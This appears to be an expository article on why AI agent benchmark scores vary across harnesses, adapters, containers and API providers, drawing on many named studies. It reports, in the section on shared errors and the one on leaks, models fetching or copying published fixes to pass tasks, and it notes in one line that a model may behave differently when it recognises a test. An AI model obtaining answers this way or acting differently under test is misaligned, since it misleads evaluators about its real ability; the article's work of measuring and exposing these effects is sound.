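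Testers have to decide what a score is meant to measure before they list its uncertainties. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy.

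As an illustration, Qwen3.8-27B passed 353 of 445 tasks in mini-SWE-agent on pool447, a score of 79.3%. The study's data are enough to fill in part of a list for this score:

| Source of uncertainty | Size in points | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between reruns | ±1.2 | Repeat the run and count the flips |
| Choice of tasks | ±1.5 | Calculate it from the number of tasks |
| Attempts lost to equipment faults | +0.1/−0.4 | Count the two lost attempts as passes, then as failures |
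| Conversations too long for the model | +1.3 | Count how many of these tasks the model passed in another harness |
| Instructions and other settings | No estimate | Change them and repeat the run |
| Mistakes in the benchmark's tests | No estimate | Check a sample of results by hand |

The first figure assumes that 13% of tasks flip between reruns, as they did for a related Qwen model in the same harness. If a share f of n tasks flips and the flips are independent, the standard uncertainty of one run is √(f/(2n)). The second figure applies only to generalized accuracy.

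Like the escaping neutrons, the effect in the fourth row can only have lowered the measured value. In 18 attempts, the conversation outgrew the model's context window and the model failed the task. It passed six of those tasks in at least one other harness, which accounts for the 1.3 points. Whether this effect belongs on the list depends on what the score is meant to measure, since running out of context is part of using mini-SWE-agent.

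Testers could fill in the settings row the way the UCNτ team handled its counting rule. Liu and Han did something close to this with an older model, Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code. In separate runs on hard45, they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, and went back to a version of the harness from a year earlier. The model passed 34 to 37 tasks in these runs, compared with 35 or 36 when they changed nothing. With only 45 tasks, though, they could have missed an effect of several points.

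## Harness errors that have been traced to a cause

Benchmark testers have an advantage over neutron physicists when two methods disagree, because a harness can log every request, response and error. Testers can use these logs to see how each failed attempt ended, but physicists have no such record for a missing proton. In several cases, testers have traced a gap between scores to a specific fault.

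### A response that ran too long

On pool447, Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code, and 9.2 points lower than in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han linked this deficit to OpenCode's limit of 32,000 output tokens per response. The model reasons in writing before it acts, and it sometimes reached the limit while still reasoning.

When the cap cuts off a response, OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue. Of its 447 attempts, 34 ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. In 32 of the 34, the project's code was still unchanged. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in more attempts (52), but Claude Code prompts the model to continue, and only one attempt ended on a cut-off response. In Claude Code, attempts with a cut-off response passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. In OpenCode, the figures were 8% and 76%.

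These records don't prove that the cap caused the failures. The model may write its longest responses on tasks it is going to fail anyway, and the harnesses also differed in other ways, such as their time limits. On hard45, OpenCode had 96 minutes per task and Claude Code had ten hours. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode ten hours, its timeouts fell from 12 to none, but its passes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89 attempts. On pool447, no OpenCode attempt had reached the time limit.

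They then tested raising the cap from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens on the 73 tasks where the cap had ended an attempt in any of their OpenCode setups, running each task twice with each cap. With the larger cap, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The model did better on 18 tasks, worse on 8 and equally well on 47. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7.6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

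The effect may also be too small to explain the whole gap. Thirteen extra passes over two runs add about 1.5 points per run on the full set of 445 tasks. Leaving out the tasks where either harness hit a limit or lost its attempt to an equipment fault gives a larger estimate, because OpenCode's deficit then shrinks from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. On these estimates, the cap accounts for between a sixth and a little over half of the gap.

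Liu and Han also gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. They tested this change on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off response or without changing any code. The pass rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29).

OpenCode's 59% pass rate on the new attempts, with nothing changed, is more informative than the difference, because OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time. The cap had cut off 33 of the 41 original attempts, but the hybrid needed its new message in only about 12 of its 82 attempts (15%), so the message was unlikely to produce a clear result.

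The cap still seems to make this model fail some tasks in every run, but different ones each time. Liu and Han also ran OpenCode on pool447 without a search program that it normally downloads, and it still trailed the other harnesses by 5.9 and 7.0 points. More than half of the 73 tasks with cut-off attempts came from setups other than the main one. Running all 445 tasks with the larger cap would be a better test, because it would count the losses whichever tasks they affected.

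It is also unclear why the model wrote such long responses. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote more than 13,000 tokens in one response.

### Connecting a harness to the benchmark

A harness built for general use needs an adapter, a piece of software that gives it the benchmark's tasks and collects its answers. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested two adapters for a harness called OpenClaw, using the model GLM 5.1 and 350 programming tasks. The model passed 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% from an earlier version of the paper.)

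With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a text listing the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable, and the grading software couldn't apply 69.1% of the model's patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the testing software created the patch from the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

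Because Zheng and colleagues counted unusable patches separately, you can estimate how much of the gap those patches explain. The minimal adapter produced a usable patch for 30.9% of the tasks, and about 62% of those patches passed. If the other tasks had passed at the same rate, the score would have been about 62% instead of 19%, so unusable patches would account for 43 of the 52 points. The real share may be smaller, because easy tasks may need shorter patches, which are easier to write correctly.

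A tester who saw only the 19.3% might have blamed the model or OpenClaw. When Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses through full adapters, the scores for one model, Qwen 3.6-flash, still differed by up to 24.3 points, and the team did not trace that gap to a cause.

A much smaller fault appeared in the three-harness comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In the Pi and OpenCode harnesses, the model and the grader used different versions of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 of 5,778 attempts, the model rebuilt part of a project with its version, and the grader then crashed on the result. These attempts counted as failures even though the model's fix might have been correct. None of them were in mini-SWE-agent, which didn't have the mismatch.

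Seven of the crashes affected Kimi K3, five in Pi and two in OpenCode. The model scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. If all seven attempts had passed instead, the gap would have been about 1.2 points. The mismatch explains none of Inkling's much larger deficit in Pi, because no Inkling attempt in Pi crashed this way.

In that comparison, the grader ran in the container the model had just used. For the benchmark's main results, the testers instead apply the model's patch to a clean copy of the project, so programs the model rebuilt don't carry over.

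### Three versions of the same test

In 2023, people noticed that LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running the test: the original, Stanford's HELM, and the one the leaderboard used, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. These programs are evaluation harnesses, but the same reasoning applies to agent harnesses.

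| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The programs used slightly different prompts and different methods of deciding which answer the model had chosen. The original took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM let the model produce text and gave it no credit unless it wrote the correct letter. The EleutherAI program calculated the probability of each complete answer, including its text.

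The EleutherAI program gave much lower scores to strong models but higher scores to weak ones. GPT-NeoX-20B did about as well as guessing in the other two programs and clearly better in the EleutherAI program. Adding a constant to every EleutherAI score could not have fixed this, because the 15 points that would have corrected LLaMA-65B's score would have made GPT-NeoX-20B's far too high. Falcon-40B ranked above LLaMA-65B only in the EleutherAI program.

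Developers then rewrote the EleutherAI version to match the original. According to a discussion on Hugging Face, the program also had a fault in how it tokenized text, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One participant reported that the scores looked normal after developers had merged two changes, so it is hard to say how much each fault contributed.

The agreement between the other two programs didn't prove them right. Hugging Face called the choice of a best method "a tricky question", because letting a model choose only among four letters may help weak models too much. But there is a good case for treating a benchmark's original procedure as correct by definition, which physicists can't do with their first measurement of the neutron lifetime.

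Even so, MMLU scores remained hard to compare. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) pointed out that developers were still reporting scores from non-standard prompts.

### Containers and providers

Two testers using the same model and harness can get different scores because of differences in the computers they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Container errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded its allotted resources, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

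Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limits to no limits. The score was 6 points higher without limits than with the strict ones (p < 0.01).

The crashes accounted for little of the difference. Tripling the specified resources cut the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't detectably change the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether reduced the error rate by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4 points.

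The extra memory made new approaches possible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis software, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Anthropic was removing an equipment fault when it raised resources to about three times the specified amount, but further increases made the test easier.

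The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, each attempted ten times, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since made changes of this kind. When they revised the benchmark in May, they reported that eight of its 89 tasks had lacked the resources for at least one valid approach (Terminal-Bench, 2026). For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to set each task's resources and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. According to Terminal-Bench, most of the remaining errors are model refusals and responses that exceed the output limit, the same kind of limit that caused problems in OpenCode.

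The company that runs the model can also introduce error. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies offer the same one. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a comparison in which gpt-oss-120b's scores on a mathematics competition differed noticeably between companies, even though the testers averaged 32 runs for each.

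Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looked for the causes of such differences. The research group ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived, and Epoch AI marked the answer wrong if three retries also failed. Others returned empty or incomplete responses, or had a lower output limit than they advertised.

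Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort, but its scores on Amazon Bedrock were the same at all three levels. Epoch AI found that the setting wasn't reaching Amazon from OpenRouter, the service that passed on the requests. Testing a single provider is enough to detect this fault, because the scores should have changed with the setting.

Any of these faults could look like a harness effect if two harnesses use different providers, and a difference in how the harnesses connect to the same model could too. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. Liu and Han worried about a similar effect, because Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer. But Claude Code had at most a small lead with Claude Opus 5.5, which needs no such layer.

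Comparing providers with each other shows only that they differ, so a reference helps. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes running the model on the testers' own computers and expressing each provider's accuracy as a percentage of that result. This can identify a provider that does worse than the reference, but a mistake in the reference would affect every comparison.

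### Errors that every harness shares

Liu and Han cut off web access because, in their early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. In 152 of these, they cited the number of the task's own problem report or fix. Of the attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

Liu and Han found the problem by searching the logs of the models' tool calls, and discarded the results. Comparing harnesses would not have revealed it, because a model with web access could find the fix under any harness, and the scores would all have been too high.

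However, the error affected some models more than others. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. A comparison would therefore have favoured DeepSeek and Qwen, and testers could have mistaken their advantage for programming skill.

Even with the web blocked, a model can sometimes find the fix for a task inside its container. Zheng and colleagues discovered that many of their containers held the project's later history, including the fix. They deleted that history and retested eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks. No model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points, while Qwen 3.6-flash's fell by 2.0. Each score came from a single run, so the smaller falls could be due to chance.

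Faulty tasks are another shared error. One Terminal-Bench task called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different database language, so a model that followed the instructions could fail in every harness. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in *Benchmarks as Software*. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders, so the ranking alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

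### Turning one harness into another

When the logs don't show why two harnesses give different scores, testers can replace parts of one harness with parts of the other. But the effect of a change may depend on the rest of the harness. For example, when Liu and Han turned off the written reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on hard45 fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. These figures are uncertain because they come from 45 tasks and two runs of each setup.

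In an invented example, a model passes 70% of tasks in harness A and 80% in harness B. B has a longer output cap, a message that makes the model continue after a cut-off response, and a better search tool. Cut-off responses lower A's score by 8 points, and either the longer cap or the message alone would recover all 8. The better search tool adds 2 points regardless of the other parts. The example assumes that the testers have averaged enough runs to remove random error.

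| Parts of B added to A | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Search tool | 72% |
| Longer cap | 78% |
| Message | 78% |
| Longer cap and message | 78% |
| Longer cap and search tool | 80% |
| Message and search tool | 80% |
| All three | 80% |

Suppose the testers turn A into B by adding the cap, then the message, then the search tool, and the score rises by 8, 0 and 2 points. The cap seems to explain most of the gap and the message none of it. If they add the message before the cap, the score rises by 8 points with the message and 0 with the cap. The total is 10 points either way, but the points attributed to the cap and the message depend on which is added first.

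They could instead add each part to A separately. The gains are then 8, 8 and 2 points, which add up to 18, but the gap is only 10. If they start from B and remove each part separately, the losses are 0, 0 and 2 points. They might conclude that neither the cap nor the message matters, even though removing both would lower the score by 8 points.

Youden's four-run plan, which here means testing A unchanged and A with each possible pair of new parts, also gives wrong results. The estimated gains are 4 points each for the cap and the message and 6 for the search tool, three times its real value. Both runs with the search tool also have either the cap or the message, so neither loses points to cut-off responses. One of the two runs without the search tool, A unchanged, does lose points this way, and the plan counts part of that loss as a gain from the search tool.

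Some parts may not work separately. Suppose B's instructions tell the model to use an editing tool that A doesn't have. If the testers move only the instructions to A, the model keeps trying to call a missing tool, and the score might fall to 60%, lower than in either harness. Adding the tool would then raise the score a lot, but much of that gain would only recover the points lost in the previous step.

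Testing all eight combinations in the table would reveal what each part does in every setting, but it would take about 72 runs, at the nine or so per combination that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for a 2-point difference. With ten parts, there would be 1,024 combinations. Far fewer runs would be needed if we started with the logs, where we would find attempts in A ending on cut-off responses, and then tested only the cap and the message.

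## Whether a model has a score apart from its harness

Both neutron methods measure the same lifetime, unless one of the exotic theories is right. Two harnesses would similarly measure the same thing if the model had a true score, to which each harness added its own error. But a model can't attempt a programming task without a harness, so nobody can measure that score directly, and it may not exist, like some of Campbell and Fiske's psychological traits.

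### Three possible measurands

A tester who reports a model's score could be trying to measure any of these:

- how well the model does in one particular harness, as people will use it
- how well it does on average across a range of harnesses
- the best it can do when testers put a lot of effort into elicitation

Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks in harness A and 80% in harness B, after enough reruns to make random error negligible. Whether this gap reveals an error depends on what the tester wants to measure. If the tester is choosing between two products, each made up of the model and one of the harnesses, both scores are right. If the tester wants the average over these two harnesses, the true value is 75%, and each score is off by 5 points. If the tester wants the best the model can do, the true value is at least 80%, so A's score is at least 10 points too low and B's may be too low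 as well.

To calculate the average, testers need a list of harnesses, and there is no natural one. Adding a crude harness to the list may lower every model's average, although no model has changed. Zhang and colleagues mention that there is also no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are, so the spread of scores depends on which ones the testers happen to pick.

### Weak elicitation and leaked answers

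The best possible score matters most in safety testing, where testers want to know whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. A low score may mean that the model can't do the tasks, or only that the testers didn't find a way to get it to do them. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harnesses usually differed more in how often a model produced an answer than in how good its answers were on the questions it answered in every harness.

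*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ways to improve a model's performance. Testers can prompt it to break a task into parts, give it tools, have it write several answers and pick the best, or set up several copies to criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques matched the improvement from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. UK AISI also reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power during a test changed the measured capability of agents and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve.

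Weak elicitation can only lower a model's score, just as neutrons escaping during storage can only shorten the measured lifetime. When two harnesses give different scores, the higher one is therefore usually the better estimate of the best the model can do, but luck and leaked answers can make it too high.

If testers try many harnesses and report the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. If ten harnesses were equally good and each score had a random error of 1.5 points, the highest would be about 2.3 points too high on average. To avoid this, testers can choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness-Bench* with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 workplace tasks. Choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of one for all of them, changed the average score on the remaining tasks by less than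 0.2 points, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends marking every model's answers in the same way. Under the guidance, the purpose of the test determines whether every model should also get the same prompts and settings. A prompt that works badly for a model is little help to testers who want to know what that model can do. The guidance also warns that elicitation can overfit, and asks testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It does not formally cover agent evaluations, though the network expects many of the practices to apply to them.

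Leaks can inflate scores by much more than luck does. Before releasing *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, its developers found that a leading model had copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the developers blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, nearly a third fewer. A harness can also leak answers. The official harness for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, shows the model worked examples. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), researchers found that the airline examples overlapped with the benchmark's own test.

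A tool can both improve elicitation and leak answers. With web search, a model can look up the documentation it needs, but also the solution. If it scores higher in a harness with web access, testers have to read the logs to find out why.

### When the harness effect reverses

Adding a constant could not reconcile the MMLU scores from different programs, because the gap between programs had opposite signs for strong and weak models. A harness effect whose size or direction depends on the model is called an interaction.

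Yao and colleagues also ran seven of their models on 26 tasks that involve images or other non-text material. These are the average scores, out of 100, for two models in two harnesses:

| | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.5 | 50.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.1 | 72.7 |

Terra scored 20.2 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, while Kimi-K3 scored 44.6 points higher in OpenClaw. On average, the two models scored 12.2 points lower in Codex. If testers added 12.2 points to every Codex score to correct for this, the gap between Terra's two scores would grow from 20.2 to 32.4 points, and Kimi-K3 would still score 32.4 points higher in OpenClaw.

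You can measure the interaction by calculating what each score would be if the effects of the model and the harness just added together. The average of all four scores is 55.4. Terra's average is 5.0 points above that and the Codex average is 6.1 points below it, so you would expect Terra to score 54.3 in Codex. It scored 70.5, which is 16.2 points more. The other three scores also differ from their expected values by 16.2 points, so the interaction is much larger than the effect of the model or the harness alone.

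These are some of the most extreme numbers in the study, and each combination attempted the 26 tasks only once. On the 274 general tasks, both models scored one or two points higher in OpenClaw. The reversal also depends on giving partial credit. If you count only the tasks completed in full, both models did better in OpenClaw, Terra by six tasks to four and Kimi-K3 by eight to none.

The logs can show why a harness suits one model and not another. On the general tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, it kept trying to call a file-reading tool that OpenCode provides and Goose doesn't, while other models read files through Goose's command line. Yao and colleagues found these failed calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so the missing tool can't explain the whole gap. In some other attempts, the model made the key decisions but kept reconsidering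 the details and never wrote a plan.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, reports a reversal after a much smaller change. Four models handled 156 customer cases in a simulated bank, and Huyut counted a case as correct if the model did everything the bank's rules required and nothing they prohibited. One harness put the bank's manual in the prompt, and another differed only in that the model had to search the manual for the relevant sections. With search, the share of correct cases fell from 89.7% to 82.1% for qwen3.8-flash-next but rose from 84.6% to 89.7% for deepseek-v4-flash. A test for interaction across all four models and five harnesses gave p = 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

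### Why more tasks don't help

One response to interaction is to define a model's score as its average over many harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well existing benchmarks rank models by that average. It uses generalizability theory, which splits the variance in test results by cause.

Reliability in this theory is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between the things you want to rank. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the true ones. For ranking models, the formula is

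reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h)).

Here t is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. M is the variance of the models' true averages. MT is how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task, and MH, the interaction, is how much they change from harness to harness. E is everything else, including variation between reruns. If a harness raises every model's score equally, that effect doesn't appear in the formula, because it doesn't change the ranking.

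Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t, but it does nothing to MH/h. However many tasks there are, the reliability can't exceed M / (M + MH/h). In this invented example, M is 4, MT is 20, MH is 6 and E is 60:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.57 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.71 |

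Tripling the number of tasks barely helps, while tripling the number of harnesses helps a lot for the same number of attempts.

Ranking model–harness pairs is much easier, because the interaction is then part of what you want to measure. The formula becomes

reliability = (M + H + MH) / (M + H + MH + (MT + HT + E)/t),

where H is the variance between harnesses and HT represents how much their relative strengths change from task to task. If H is 2 and HT is 10 in the example, the reliability with 50 tasks is 0.87.

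Hardy and colleagues applied these formulas to 29,923 attempts from nine benchmarks on a public leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model) and 13 harnesses. Depending on the benchmark, the reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for model-harness pairs but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise that value only to 0.153, and would raise the reliability for models by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. A leaderboard that is excellent for choosing a product can therefore be poor for ranking the models inside the products.

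The exact values for models are uncertain because the leaderboard has few harnesses. No benchmark had more than three harnesses, and six benchmarks had only two. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 24 models formed 26 model-harness pairs, so only two models ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

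Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. But the score would then measure a model's ability across many kinds of work, which is no use to someone who wants to know about programming.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can recover from one only if the harness reports the error. They also cite SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code.

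In their own experiment, they ran three models twice in each of three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The simplest harness never retried a failed tool call, while the fullest had the model check its own work and could return to an earlier step. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within each harness, the three models scored within 5 points of each other. The variance across harnesses averaged 18.5 and the variance across models averaged 2.4, a ratio of 7.8.

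Wang and colleagues proved that an interaction adds the same amount to both of these averages. In this experiment it adds about 1.8. Subtracting it leaves variances of 16.7 for the harnesses and 0.6 for the models, a ratio of about 30, so the published ratio understates how much larger the harnesses' effect was than the models'.

The design made a large ratio likely, though. Zhang and colleagues chose models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They don't claim the ratio holds in general. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those swaps depend on a gap of half a point. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task, which is surprisingly close, because two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three if 13% of tasks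 flip between reruns.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a very different set of models, from the small GPT-5-nano to leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 gap between the best and worst harnesses.

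This number isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 7.8, which is a ratio of variances and equals a ratio of about 2.8 in the spread of scores. Shi and colleagues also ran each model in only two harnesses, its developer's own and Terminus-2, so half of the possible pairs of model and harness are missing. For example, no Claude model ran in Codex.

In their second experiment, on 82 hard tasks, the harness made more difference among the strongest models. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. That 8.5-point gap is as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when both ran in Terminus-2. The difference is only seven tasks in a single run, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' claim about similar models.

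*SWE-Bench Pro V2* splits up the variance of individual pass-or-fail results for three models in three harnesses. It attributes 31.7% of the variance to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 0.4% to the interaction between model and harness. The remaining 65% is variation in how a particular attempt at a task turned out. The model's share is small because single results depend so much on the task and on chance. Much of the variation from those two sources averages out over 642 tasks, and the model accounts for 80% of the variance that remains when they are excluded.

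The same split is possible for other studies that published a score for every combination of model and harness. These percentages show how much of the variance in average scores comes from each source:

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Huyut, four models | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
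| Yao and colleagues, without the two weakest | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |

The last column includes some random error, because most of these studies ran each combination only once. Even so, the shares clearly depend on which models are included. In the general tasks of Yao and colleagues, leaving out the two weakest models lowers the model's share from 51% to 31% and raises the harness's from 11% to 28%, even though the harnesses are the same.

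There is probably no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. Shi and colleagues' result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which is restricted to similar models. But that restriction makes the claim less informative. The more alike the models are, the less their scores can vary, and if the models were identical, any harness effect would be larger than the model effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good test of similarity, since the leaderboard scores they used to choose their models also depend on harnesses.

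The choice of harnesses matters just as much. Mini-SWE-agent's results in Liu and Han's study showed that a simple harness isn't necessarily a weak one. Huyut's pooled results varied by only 4.8 points between harnesses, but individual models' results varied by 1.9 to 11.5 points. Some failures were almost the same with every harness. For example, no harness stopped the models from often miscounting the days in a 14-day withdrawal period.

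The effect of a harness can also depend on the benchmark. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses about 60,000 results from safety tests. The choice of harness explained very little of the variance by itself, and its interaction with the choice of benchmark explained about three times as much. For one model on one benchmark, changing the harness moved the safety score by 47.5 points.

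Harnesses may matter less as models improve. Zhang and colleagues reject this idea because developers have made harnesses more complex as models have become more capable. Yao and colleagues' results give it some support. Scores varied less between harnesses for models with higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.76, though across only ten models. But even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 points between harnesses.

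### Fixing, disclosing or varying the harness

The cheapest way to compare models is to run them all in one harness. The ranking is valid for that harness and will often hold in others if the models' scores are far apart. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling came last of the three models in every harness, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, within two points of each other, swapped places in one. A fixed harness can also favour some models, especially if developers trained them to work in it. Terminus-2 gives a model a command line but no image or web tools, and Shi and colleagues caution against attributing every failure there to the model.

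Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a "harness card" listing details such as the tools, time limits, retry rules and method of shortening the conversation. The card would let other testers repeat the measurement and check whether two scores came from similar conditions. It wouldn't let them convert a score from one harness to another, because models and harnesses interact. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat disclosure as a minimum and say that a valid comparison between models also requires testers to use a single harness or vary it by design.

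Varying the harness is the only one of these remedies that reveals an interaction. The smallest version uses two models and two harnesses. It needn't be expensive, since the model fees for all 1,800 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came to about $216. With 100 tasks per run, however, testers would miss differences of a few points, and they could learn little from two harnesses about a model's average over all harnesses. Hardy and colleagues recommend estimating how much adding tasks could improve the ranking before paying for them, and spending the money on more harnesses if the improvement would be very small.

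A company that plans to use one model in one harness has a simpler problem. Huyut argues that a bank should test the pair it will use, and that a result from one harness no longer applies if the bank changes how the model gets its instructions. American supervisors' guidance on checking models, revised in April 2026, excludes AI agents.

Testers who want the best score each model can reach need to tune the harness for each model separately, because a harness that suits one model may underestimate another. But if they spend a month tuning it for one model and an afternoon for another, the gap between the scores will partly reflect the difference in effort.

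## Models and harnesses that change between runs

In standard physics all free neutrons are alike, so the neutrons in MAMBO I in the 1980s had the same lifetime as the ones in UCNτ decades later. They would differ only under an unusual theory, such as the proposal that new neutrons start in an excited state. Physicists therefore worry mainly about drift in their equipment, such as the slowly slipping ring at NIST. Benchmark testers often have to worry about changes in the model too, because many models run on a provider's computers, and the provider can change those models from one week to the next.

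If a tester runs harness A this week and harness B next week, anything that changed in between contributes to the gap between their scores. Freezing the model and both harnesses prevents this, but it doesn't remove differences that arise because the model's training suits one harness better or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Changes by the provider

To use a hosted model, a tester sends requests to an endpoint, an online address where the provider offers a model under a particular name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the system behind that name can change. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. Either way, the name stays the same and nothing in the response reveals the change.

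In an early study of such changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023 compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This gave them a measure of random error to compare with the differences between versions. But OpenAI had labelled the versions as different, so the study is not evidence that a model can change without notice.

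In a 2026 case, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same endpoint name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at a newer version at any time. Testers can often choose a dated name instead, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which should always refer to the same model. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the provider can still change how it runs that model.

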